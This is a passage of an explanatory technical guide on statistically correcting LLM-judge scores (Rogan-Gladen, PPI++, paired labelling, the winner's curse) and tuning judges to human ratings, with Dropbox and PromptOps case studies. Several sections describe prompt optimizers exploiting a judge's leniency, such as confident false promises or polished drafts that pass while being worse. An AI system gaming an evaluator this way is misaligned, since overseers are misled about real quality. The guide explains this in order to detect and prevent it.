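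Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval shorter than 0.1. The judge has a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90, and it passes 30% of outputs. This is an easy case, because a judge with that specificity would pass 30% even if every output were bad. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the interval is shorter because it can't extend below zero. With labels for 100 good and 100 bad outputs, their published formula gives a length of about 0.13. Reaching 0.1 takes about 180 of each, so the 200 may be the number of each kind rather than the total. The shop would need roughly 780 labels for an interval that short, or about 250 if it used only the human labels and ignored the judge.

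### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) calculates the judge's pass rate minus the staff's on the labelled drafts, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the rest. It doesn't need estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The shop's judge passed 85 of the 100 labelled drafts and staff passed 80, so PPI subtracts five percentage points.

A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ (lambda) for how much to rely on the judge:

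corrected score = staff's pass rate on labelled drafts + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled drafts − judge's pass rate on labelled drafts).

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight for the shop is about 0.52. If the judge passed 88% of the unlabelled drafts, this would suggest they were slightly better than the labelled ones, and PPI++ would raise the staff's 0.80 to about 0.82.

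With 100 labels and a pass rate of 85% on 2,000 unlabelled drafts, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's raw pass rate** | 0.85 | ±0.02 |
| **Staff labels alone** | 0.80 | ±0.08 |
| **Rogan-Gladen** | 0.80 | ±0.14 |
| **PPI** | 0.80 | ±0.08 |
| **PPI++** | 0.80 | ±0.07 |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin of error, but its interval misses the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same pool. It also proves that for pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be.

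The gain over the labels alone is still small for this judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many labels a corrected estimate is worth:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all drafts)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the staff's. For the shop ρ² is 0.24, so 100 labels do the work of about 130. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to be worth using.

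Rogan-Gladen works better when the labelled drafts contain a different mix of good and bad from the new ones. If a new prompt makes 95% of drafts good and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge passes 91.6% of the drafts. Rogan-Gladen corrects this to 95%, but with the old labels PPI gives 87% and PPI++ gives 83%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. PPI++ therefore suits cases where the labelled drafts are a random sample of those being evaluated, while Rogan-Gladen can use older labels if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

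Correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots across 100 random splits of the human votes, using 10% of the votes for calibration. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, correction raised the share of splits with a perfect ranking from 0% to 37%. For GPT-4.1 the share fell from 86% to 46%, because its raw ranking was usually correct and the correction added noise. With 40% of the votes for calibration, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, giving a perfect ranking in 75% of splits, compared with 61% without it.

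### One set of labels for two systems

After an optimization run, the shop may have labels for the original prompt's drafts but none for the new prompt's. Reusing the old error rates would halve the labelling. With one set of rates for both prompts, the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to

corrected difference = raw difference / J.

The correction cannot change which prompt is ahead as long as J is positive. If the judge ranks the prompts in the wrong order, the correction makes that wrong ranking look more convincing.

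Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied how much a judge's error rates can differ between two systems before using the same correction for both does harm. In one simulation, the second system was truly five points better, and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the first system's outputs. As J on the second system's outputs rose above 0.3, the estimate from the shared correction moved further from the true difference. When the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger error than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system produced intervals that contained the true difference at close to the nominal 95% rate.

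In the second test, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on their real answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler calibrated on a random third of the questions, using only Qwen's answers to them for the shared correction.

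On biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw scores** | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, shared labels** | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, separate labels** | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
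| **PPI++, separate labels** | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw scores already favoured the wrong model, and sharing the labels made this worse. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw gap of −12.7 by the 0.38 measured on Qwen's answers, giving a corrected gap of about −33.

PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated the winner's lead, and both of its intervals in the table miss the true value. The judges' scores gave little information about Gemma's accuracy, so the PPI++ estimates depended mostly on the 239 calibration questions. Those questions probably happened to be easy for Gemma, which would explain why the estimates using either judge are too high by a similar amount.

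On maths, the shared correction gave the wrong result even though neither judge's J differed clearly between the two models. Gemma was truly 0.3 points ahead, but the correction put it 8.9 points behind with Mistral as the judge and 5.7 behind with Gemma 4 as the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. The intervals for the difference in J included zero, but they were so wide that this was weak evidence that the labels could be shared.

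On law, Mistral's raw scores were about 39 points too high for both models. The two errors almost cancelled, so the raw difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. The shared correction changed the difference to 12.6 points. Fiedler attributes the accurate raw result to luck, since nothing in the scores showed that the errors would cancel.

### An optimized prompt that only looks better

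A constructed example shows how the same thing can happen with two prompts. Prompt A is the original. Prompt B is an optimized prompt whose polished drafts make the judge more lenient:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| **True share of good drafts** | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **Judge's sensitivity** | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| **Judge's specificity** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Judge's pass rate** | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| **Corrected with A's error rates** | 0.60 | 0.72 |
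| **Corrected with its own error rates** | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The judge passes 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.7025 of B's drafts. With A's error rates, the corrected pass rate is (0.7025 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 ≈ 0.72. With B's own error rates, it is (0.7025 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.55.

B is five points worse than A, but it leads by eight points in the raw scores and by 12 after the shared correction. If the shop had 100 labels for A's drafts and 2,000 judged drafts from each prompt, the interval for B's lead would run from about 7 to 17 points. The result would look reliable, and more judge calls would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

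Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the error into parts. Let δ be the change in the pass rate caused by the judge's different behaviour on the new drafts:

δ = change in sensitivity × new quality + change in false-pass rate × (1 − new quality).

In the example, δ = 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.45 ≈ 0.118, and the extra false passes account for more than three quarters of it. The errors in the comparison are then

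raw error = δ − (1 − J) × true difference ≈ 0.13,

error after correcting with A's rates = δ / J ≈ 0.17,

where J is the judge's J for prompt A. The correction removes the shrinkage that an imperfect judge causes, but it magnifies δ. When two prompts are close in quality there is little shrinkage to remove, so the correction usually does more harm than good if the error rates have changed. Optimizing against the judge's score makes such a change more likely.

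### How far the error rates moved in practice

Li measured this problem with coding agents, which are language models that fix faults in software. The study compared 20 pairs of agent configurations, most pairing an older version with a newer one, on 250 software issues. Three judges read the code changes, and the projects' tests provided the reference verdicts.

Using the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. Part of that increase is noise from dividing by a small J, typically between 0.19 and 0.38. But when Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the version, the correction multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

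The judges also passed a larger share of the stronger agents' failures. On the same issues, the better half of 35 agents had false-pass rates 21 to 26 percentage points higher than the weaker half. The tests contain mistakes, and a separate model disputed the test result for 23% of the failures that most judges had passed. Those disputes were no more common for the strong agents, so test mistakes probably don't explain the gap.

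A second experiment by Li is closer to the shop's work. Two customer-service agents, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, handled retail requests, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. The GPT-4o agent scored nine points lower than the Claude agent on that check, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it almost 18 points higher.

Claude's agent regularly called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade. GPT-6 Sol cited that rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, while the database check did not test for it. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the rule matters. An optimizer can add or remove a habit like this in every reply by changing one line of the prompt, so the shop should read the judge's reasons for rejecting drafts that staff passed.

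These experiments compare different agents. Two prompts for the same task model may differ less, but the shop can't know whether they do without labels from both prompts.

### Labelling both prompts on the same messages

The whole search therefore needs two sets of fresh human labels, one for the starting prompt and one for the final prompt, and none for the 20 or more candidates in between. Fiedler notes that even a team hoping to use one calibration for both systems needs labels from both first, to check that the judge's error rates on them match.

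Staff should label drafts for the same random messages under both prompts. A difficult message tends to produce bad drafts under either one, and comparing the two drafts message by message removes much of this shared variation. For prompts A and B, the variance of the measured difference is

[0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45 − 2c] / number of messages,

where *c* is the covariance between the two prompts' results. Li found a correlation of about 0.6 between agents' results on the same tasks. At that level *c* is 0.146, and pairing cuts the variance by 60%.

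With 100 messages and 200 labels, the margin of error is about nine points. Staff would typically find B five points worse, with an interval from 14 points worse to 4 points better. This interval rules out the 12-point gain but doesn't show that B is worse. The shop would need about 310 messages, or 620 labels, for a true difference of five points to reach twice its standard error. If it used different messages for each prompt, it would need about 1,560 labels.

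Testing both prompts on the same messages isn't always better than using separate messages for each. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves that the more efficient design depends on how the two prompts' scores vary together. If one prompt did well mainly on messages where the other did badly, separate messages would give a more precise comparison. That seems unlikely for two prompts written for the same task.

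Adding the judge's verdicts to a paired comparison may make the estimate only slightly more precise. In Li's simulated audits with 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval for the difference from 14.9 to 14.2 points, about 5%. Two versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the judge has fewer real differences to detect, and its errors on both versions add noise.

The correction can be more valuable when the judge's bias hides an improvement. Arawjo constructed data in which the judge rewards length and a new prompt makes feedback shorter and better. On 60 items, the judge scored the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one on a 25-point scale. After the scores were corrected with 15 labelled items under each prompt, the new prompt was 1.43 points ahead (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The true gain was 1.5. Checking the judge's agreement with the human labels wouldn't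 have revealed the problem, because agreement looked very good (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

Pass/fail verdicts also need correction, even when the judge's agreement with humans is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per prompt and treats 15 as the minimum. Those numbers are enough to make a correction, but too small to show which of two similar pass rates is higher.

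### The luck of the best candidate

Even with a perfect judge, the best-scoring prompt's score would overstate its quality. This effect, called the winner's curse in statistics, arises whenever a team uses the same data to choose a prompt and to report its quality. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it doesn't require any training of the model.

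Suppose the expected judge scores of 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and scoring each prompt on 200 messages adds independent noise of 2.5 points. The best-scoring prompt will then appear about 6 points better than the average candidate. If both spreads are roughly normal, the real part of that lead is

2² / (2² + 2.5²) ≈ 39%,

or about 2.3 points. The remaining 3.7 points would disappear on new messages. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of calculation by having small Qwen models write four revisions of a prompt at a time. Across nine settings and samples of 8 to 256 items, the share of the best revision's advantage that survived on held-out data was close to what sampling noise predicts.

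*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how large a gain luck alone can produce when no candidate is better than the original. For a GEPA run with nine candidates and 100 questions, the typical gain was 2.6 points, and one time in 20 it exceeded 4.6. For 20 evaluations on 50 maths problems, these figures were 6.2 and 9.8 points.

Some published gains may be no larger than luck would produce. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts for classifying online comments improved accuracy on the worst-served group by 1.9 points, while luck alone would be expected to improve it by 2.7 points. On a second task, the best prompt's gain was 2.7 times what luck would produce, so optimization can also produce real gains.

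Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the selection, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that they can be too optimistic for an option chosen because it scored best. The simplest remedy is to choose one prompt, then test it on messages not used in the search. The problem returns if the shop labels drafts from five finalists and reports the best result.

Scoring fresh messages with the same judge removes the luck but not the judge's leniency. In the constructed example, prompt B would again score about 0.70 on any number of new messages. Human labels on fresh messages address both problems.

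Teams must also not use those labels to develop the judge. Arawjo warns that if a team reads even a few disagreements and adjusts the judge prompt, the correction will remove too little of the judge's error.

### The shop's final comparison

Before the search, the shop could set aside 100 random customer messages. When the search ends, it makes no further changes to the final prompt or the judge. It then generates one draft per message with the original prompt and one with the final prompt, and has staff label all 200 drafts in shuffled order. At one minute per draft, this takes one person a little over three hours.

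The earlier calibration set of 150 drafts can't replace this step. Its third prompt was the leader at the time, but the optimizer may have revised it since, and the shop may have used those labels to improve the judge. Even the original prompt needs new labels, because the staff's standards may have shifted.

The main result is the difference between the two human pass rates, calculated message by message. The shop can add the judge's verdicts through PPI++, using labels from both prompts. It should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each prompt, with intervals. In the constructed example, with 100 labels per prompt, the drop in specificity from 0.80 to 0.60 would be only about twice its standard error, so a smaller sample could easily miss it.

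If the interval for the difference includes zero, the shop can label more messages or keep the original prompt. The new prompt's higher judge score is not a reason to switch, because the optimizer selected that prompt for scoring high with the judge.

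## Tuning a judge to human ratings: Dropbox and PromptOps

A team can use human labels to improve the judge, but must keep the labels for the final comparison out of its development. An optimizer rewrites the judge's prompt and scores each version by how well the judge agrees with people. Once that agreement is good enough, the judge can grade far more outputs than people could. Human labels are essential because judges tuned without them may only learn to agree with one another, as in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

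### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dash, a search and chat product from the file-storage company Dropbox, finds company documents that match a query. Its ranking model learns to order them from query–document pairs with relevance ratings. To get these ratings, Dropbox has a small group of people rate internal documents, tunes a judge to match their ratings, and uses the judge to produce hundreds of thousands or even millions more (Meyerzon, 2026, *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*).

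People and the judge both rate relevance from 1 (no meaningful connection) to 5 (a perfect match), and people add a short explanation. Some of the judge's mistakes come from missing knowledge, such as what "diet sprite" means at Dropbox (a performance management tool), so the judge can look up such terms before rating.

Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, measure error by squaring the gap between the judge's rating and the human's, averaging the squares and rescaling to a range of 0 to 100. If the human gave a 5, a 4 from the judge therefore adds much less to the error than a 1. Output that the software can't read counts as completely wrong.

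The judge first ran on OpenAI's o3, which cost too much for the volume Dropbox needed. The same prompt did worse on gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, so Wang and Meyerzon used GEPA, through the DSPy framework, to rewrite the prompt. For each disagreement between the judge and a person, GEPA received both ratings, the person's explanation and the judge's reasoning. This feedback could show, for example, that the judge had overrated a document by ignoring the date.

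The error on gpt-oss-120b fell from 8.83 to 4.86. If the error is scaled so that 100 is the largest possible squared gap, 16, the typical gap between the judge's rating and the human rating fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Adapting the prompt took one or two days instead of one or two weeks, and the cheaper model could rate 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money.

It's less clear how much of this improvement holds on new data. Early prompts copied keywords, usernames and phrases from the rated examples, which helped only on those examples, so Wang and Meyerzon told GEPA to write general rules. But they don't report a separate test set for the drop to 4.86, or how many ratings they used for tuning. If they used the same ratings to select and score the best prompt, some of the gain is due to chance.

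Some candidate prompts also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon prohibited this in the feedback text, but the model rewriting the prompt can fail to follow an instruction. *SPLICE* (2026), another prompt optimizer, locks chosen sections against edits, which seems safer for a scale or an output format.

Dropbox was more careful with the o3 judge because several systems already depended on it. People explained its worst mistakes, and the team turned the explanations into one-line rules, such as taking at least one point off documents older than a year unless they are clearly evergreen. DSPy could only choose which of these rules to add.

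### Readable output and accurate ratings

Wang and Meyerzon also tried gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model that often returned broken output. They optimized its prompt with MIPROv2, which searches for good combinations of instructions and examples:

| | Readable responses | Unreadable responses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt** | 498 | 358 | 46.88 |
| **Optimized prompt** | 847 | 9 | 17.26 |

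The whole improvement may come from better formatting. If each unreadable response counts as an error of 100, the original prompt's 358 unreadable responses account for 41.8 of its 46.88 points of error. The average error on readable responses would then be 8.7 with the original prompt and 16.4 with the optimized one, so the ratings may have become worse.

Another explanation is that the original prompt may have failed mostly on difficult documents, so that its readable responses were mostly for easier ones. The result also depends on the penalty for unreadable responses. If that penalty was less than about 89 on average, the optimized prompt's readable ratings were more accurate than the original's. Reporting unreadable responses and rating errors separately would have settled this. Dropbox decided the model was too weak for its most demanding uses anyway.

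### From a tuned judge to a better chat prompt

A few months later, Dropbox used tuned judges to optimize another prompt (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*). People reviewed internal chats on five dimensions, including whether the agent had understood the user's intent and chosen the right context. They also wrote notes and assigned failure codes, such as "stale evidence". Dropbox used DSPy to tune the judges to these reviews.

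GEPA then optimized the chat agent's system prompt. It replayed past internal chats with each candidate prompt and used the judges' scores and reasons to guide the next revision. The team compared each new prompt with the production prompt on the same chats.

After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key aspect of the request fell by 13%. Jumani and Meyerzon don't say whether people or the judges counted these failures. If the judges did, the optimizer may have exploited some of their errors. It probably didn't do so by padding answers, since the agent's responses became 9.8% shorter on average.

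### PromptOps: tuning again as labels arrive

*PromptOps* automates the decision to retune a judge. It can retune on a schedule, after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 in a stream of 500, or when the judge's error over the latest 20 or 50 labelled items reaches a threshold. After an error-triggered update, it clears that window, so the next one needs another 20 or 50 labels.

By default, the optimizer learns from the labels that arrived since the last update and compares candidate prompts on the batch before that. One optimizer has a strong model write 12 new scoring rubrics, compares them with the current one, and keeps the best. In its medium setting, it uses only 16 items for this comparison.

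The researchers tested this on German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a Gemma 4 model. After item 214, the mix of human ratings changed abruptly. The judge rated every item before the optimizer saw its label, so all the reported errors were measured on items the optimizer had not yet learned from.

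The table shows GPT-5.4-nano's median error on one type of stream, in rating points, and how it compares with a prompt that nobody optimized:

| Items | Rewriting the rubric | GEPA, then choosing examples |
|---|---|---|
| **164–214, before the change** | 0.36 (55% lower) | 0.37 (57% lower) |
| **215–265, just after it** | 1.10 (78% higher) | 0.58 (14% lower) |
| **266–417, after the next update** | 1.33 (106% higher) | 0.51 (24% lower) |
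| **418–500, after the last update** | 0.44 (36% lower) | 0.52 (19% lower) |

The rubric method did even worse after the update at item 265, probably in part because that update compared rubrics on items 96–163. Those items all came before the change, so the comparison favoured rubrics that suited the old conversations. By the update at item 417, half of the comparison batch came from after the change. A team that expects such changes should include recent labels in the comparison.

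By the end of the streams, all 12 tested combinations of judge and optimization method were ahead of the unoptimized prompt. But PromptOps never compares repeated tuning with tuning once, so the gain from repeating it is unknown. The researchers could have made that comparison by keeping the prompt from the first update, at item 20, unchanged for the rest of the stream.

Error-based updates also looked promising on another type of stream. The most responsive setting had an overall error of 0.47 with the rubric method and 0.49 with GEPA, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 on the fixed schedule. It also updated the prompt most often, so the benefit may come from more updates rather than better timing. Every item also had an immediate human label, but a company that labels every draft doesn't need a judge.

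### Choosing which drafts people label

Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with no labels and let software choose which items people should rate. The judge scores each unlabelled item at four temperatures and on five rewordings of the text. The item's uncertainty is the variance across temperatures plus the variance across rewordings. The software then looks for a batch that maximizes

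λ × total uncertainty + (1 − λ) × diversity,

where diversity is higher when the batch is spread evenly over different topics, and λ sets the balance. People label the batch, a language model analyses where the judge disagreed with them, and another call rewrites the judge prompt.

Zhen and colleagues tested this on news summaries and replies from a health-coaching agent. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds, by which point people had labelled 16% of the training items. Choosing items at random or by how densely they cluster required labelling 32–50% of them to reach similar accuracy. The error rose again in some later rounds, so Zhen and colleagues recommend stopping early.

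The method saves fewer labels than it seems to, because the test set needed labels too. Of every 100 items, 60 were for training and 40 for testing, so five rounds used about 10 labels for tuning and 40 for testing. The test results also seem to have helped determine when to stop tuning. A team doing this for the first time would need separate labels for that decision.

The method is also likely to miss confident mistakes. If the shop's judge passes an invented refund at every temperature and in every wording, the method gives the draft an uncertainty of zero. Dropbox's approach can find such cases because it compares the judge's ratings with user behaviour. It has people review documents that users clicked despite a low rating or skipped despite a high one. The shop could do the same with replies that the judge passed but customers complained about or staff rewrote before sending.

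Labels on drafts chosen in these ways are useful for tuning, but they can't be used to measure the judge's error rates because they overrepresent difficult drafts. Weighting can correct for this only if every draft had some known chance of being selected. Here the software takes the top-ranked drafts, so the rest had no chance of being selected.

### Scores from different versions of a judge

Tuning changes the judge's error rates, and that changes the scores of drafts that haven't changed at all. Suppose the shop's judge starts with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.50, and tuning changes these to 0.92 and 0.80:

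| | Good drafts | Score from old judge | Score from new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current prompt** | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| **New prompt** | 85% | 87% | 81% |

The new prompt scores higher than the current one under either judge. But if the shop compares the new prompt's 81% from the new judge with the current prompt's 85% from the old judge, it will reject an improvement.

Every score should therefore have a version number that changes whenever any part of the judge changes, including its settings. The shop should also store the drafts so that, after an update, it can rescore the current prompt and any surviving candidates without running the task model again. A pairwise optimizer such as PDO would have to rejudge its stored duels or start a new win matrix, because the old wins came from a different judge.

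Meyerzon recommends keeping a permanent set of human-reviewed examples to detect problems as prompts and models change. Running each judge version on that set shows whether an update fixed one weakness but created another. But if the set influences every decision about the judge, it gradually becomes tuning data, so the shop should add new labels from time to time.

Drafts from an optimized prompt reveal the judge's weaknesses, so it is especially tempting to retune the judge on them. Staff label the confident false promises, the judge learns to fail them, and the optimizer finds something else that the judge overrates. This can improve the judge, but it changes the scoring standard each round, so a rising score no longer shows progress. A judge tuned only on the latest drafts may also get worse at grading older ones.

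The shop should therefore retune the judge only after a search is over, using old and new labels together. But a serious exploit is a good reason to stop the search, repair the judge and rescore the pool.

### Dividing labels between tuning and testing

With few labels, an optimizer can easily select a judge prompt that scored well by luck. Suppose 13 versions of a judge prompt each agree with staff on 75% of drafts, and their errors are independent. The best scorer would agree with staff on about 92% of drafts in a labelled sample of 15, or about 85% in a sample of 50. Real versions share many errors, which reduces this effect, but the effect could have contributed to the fall in agreement from 80% to 51.9% in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*.

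*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used only 20 labelled samples to tune a judge and 10 to test it. The judge's alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Its bias on completeness shrank from −0.12 to −0.08 as half-point disagreements fell from seven to five. These bias figures fit an average over about 30 samples, not just the 10 test samples, so they probably include the samples used for tuning.

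Reusing the tuning labels also makes any correction of the judge's scores unreliable. Suppose staff pass 80 of 100 drafts, and the optimizer tunes the judge until it also passes 80, so its measured bias is zero. If the judge then passes 84% of new drafts when only 80% are good, its pass rate is four points too high, but a correction based on the tuning labels would leave it unchanged.

Two studies of related problems suggest using most labels to measure and correct a model's errors rather than to train it. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, trained a model to predict critics' wine ratings and used the remaining labels to correct its average prediction. With 10,000 labels, using about 10% for training worked best. Training on all the labels, with no correction, produced 2.2 to 3.2 times the error of averaging the human ratings. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in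 *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had models imitate survey respondents. With 1,000 human responses, bias was lowest when 20% were used for training and 80% for correction.

Both studies changed a model's weights and aimed to estimate an average, so their percentages don't transfer directly to judge prompts. Tuning a prompt may take fewer labels than tuning a network. But a prompt search needs a judge that ranks candidates well, which correction with one shared set of error rates can't provide. In the shop's example, distinguishing an 80% prompt from a 90% one would take about 230 messages with a tuned judge, down from about 460. Judge calls are cheap, so this saving alone may not justify many human labels. Tuning is more valuable if it removes an error that favours one prompt, such as overrating confident promises.

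Test labels should cover both sides of the comparison the judge will make. Kochelka and colleagues studied whether models describe false facts less faithfully than true ones. With DeepSeek, the judge they had tuned, the difference was 0.177 points on a five-point scale. With Kimi K3, which agreed better with people on held-out labels, it was 0.049, so relying on DeepSeek would have made a small effect look more than three times as large.

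The shop could split its calibration set of 150 drafts, three for each of 50 messages, into 60 for tuning and 90 for testing. All three drafts for a message should go in the same part. *Agreement Without Alignment* similarly split its data so that no article or conversation appeared in both parts. If a fifth of the test drafts are bad, the shop will have only 18 bad drafts for estimating specificity, which is enough to notice a serious failure but not a small improvement.

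Cross-fitting makes better use of scarce labels by using each one for both tuning and testing. The shop would divide the messages into five groups, tune the judge on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until every group had been the test group. Ye and colleagues found that this lowered the error of their estimates compared with a single split. However, the shop would have to tune the judge five times. Each round would also test a slightly different judge prompt, so the shop would still need some unused labels to check the one it finally adopts.
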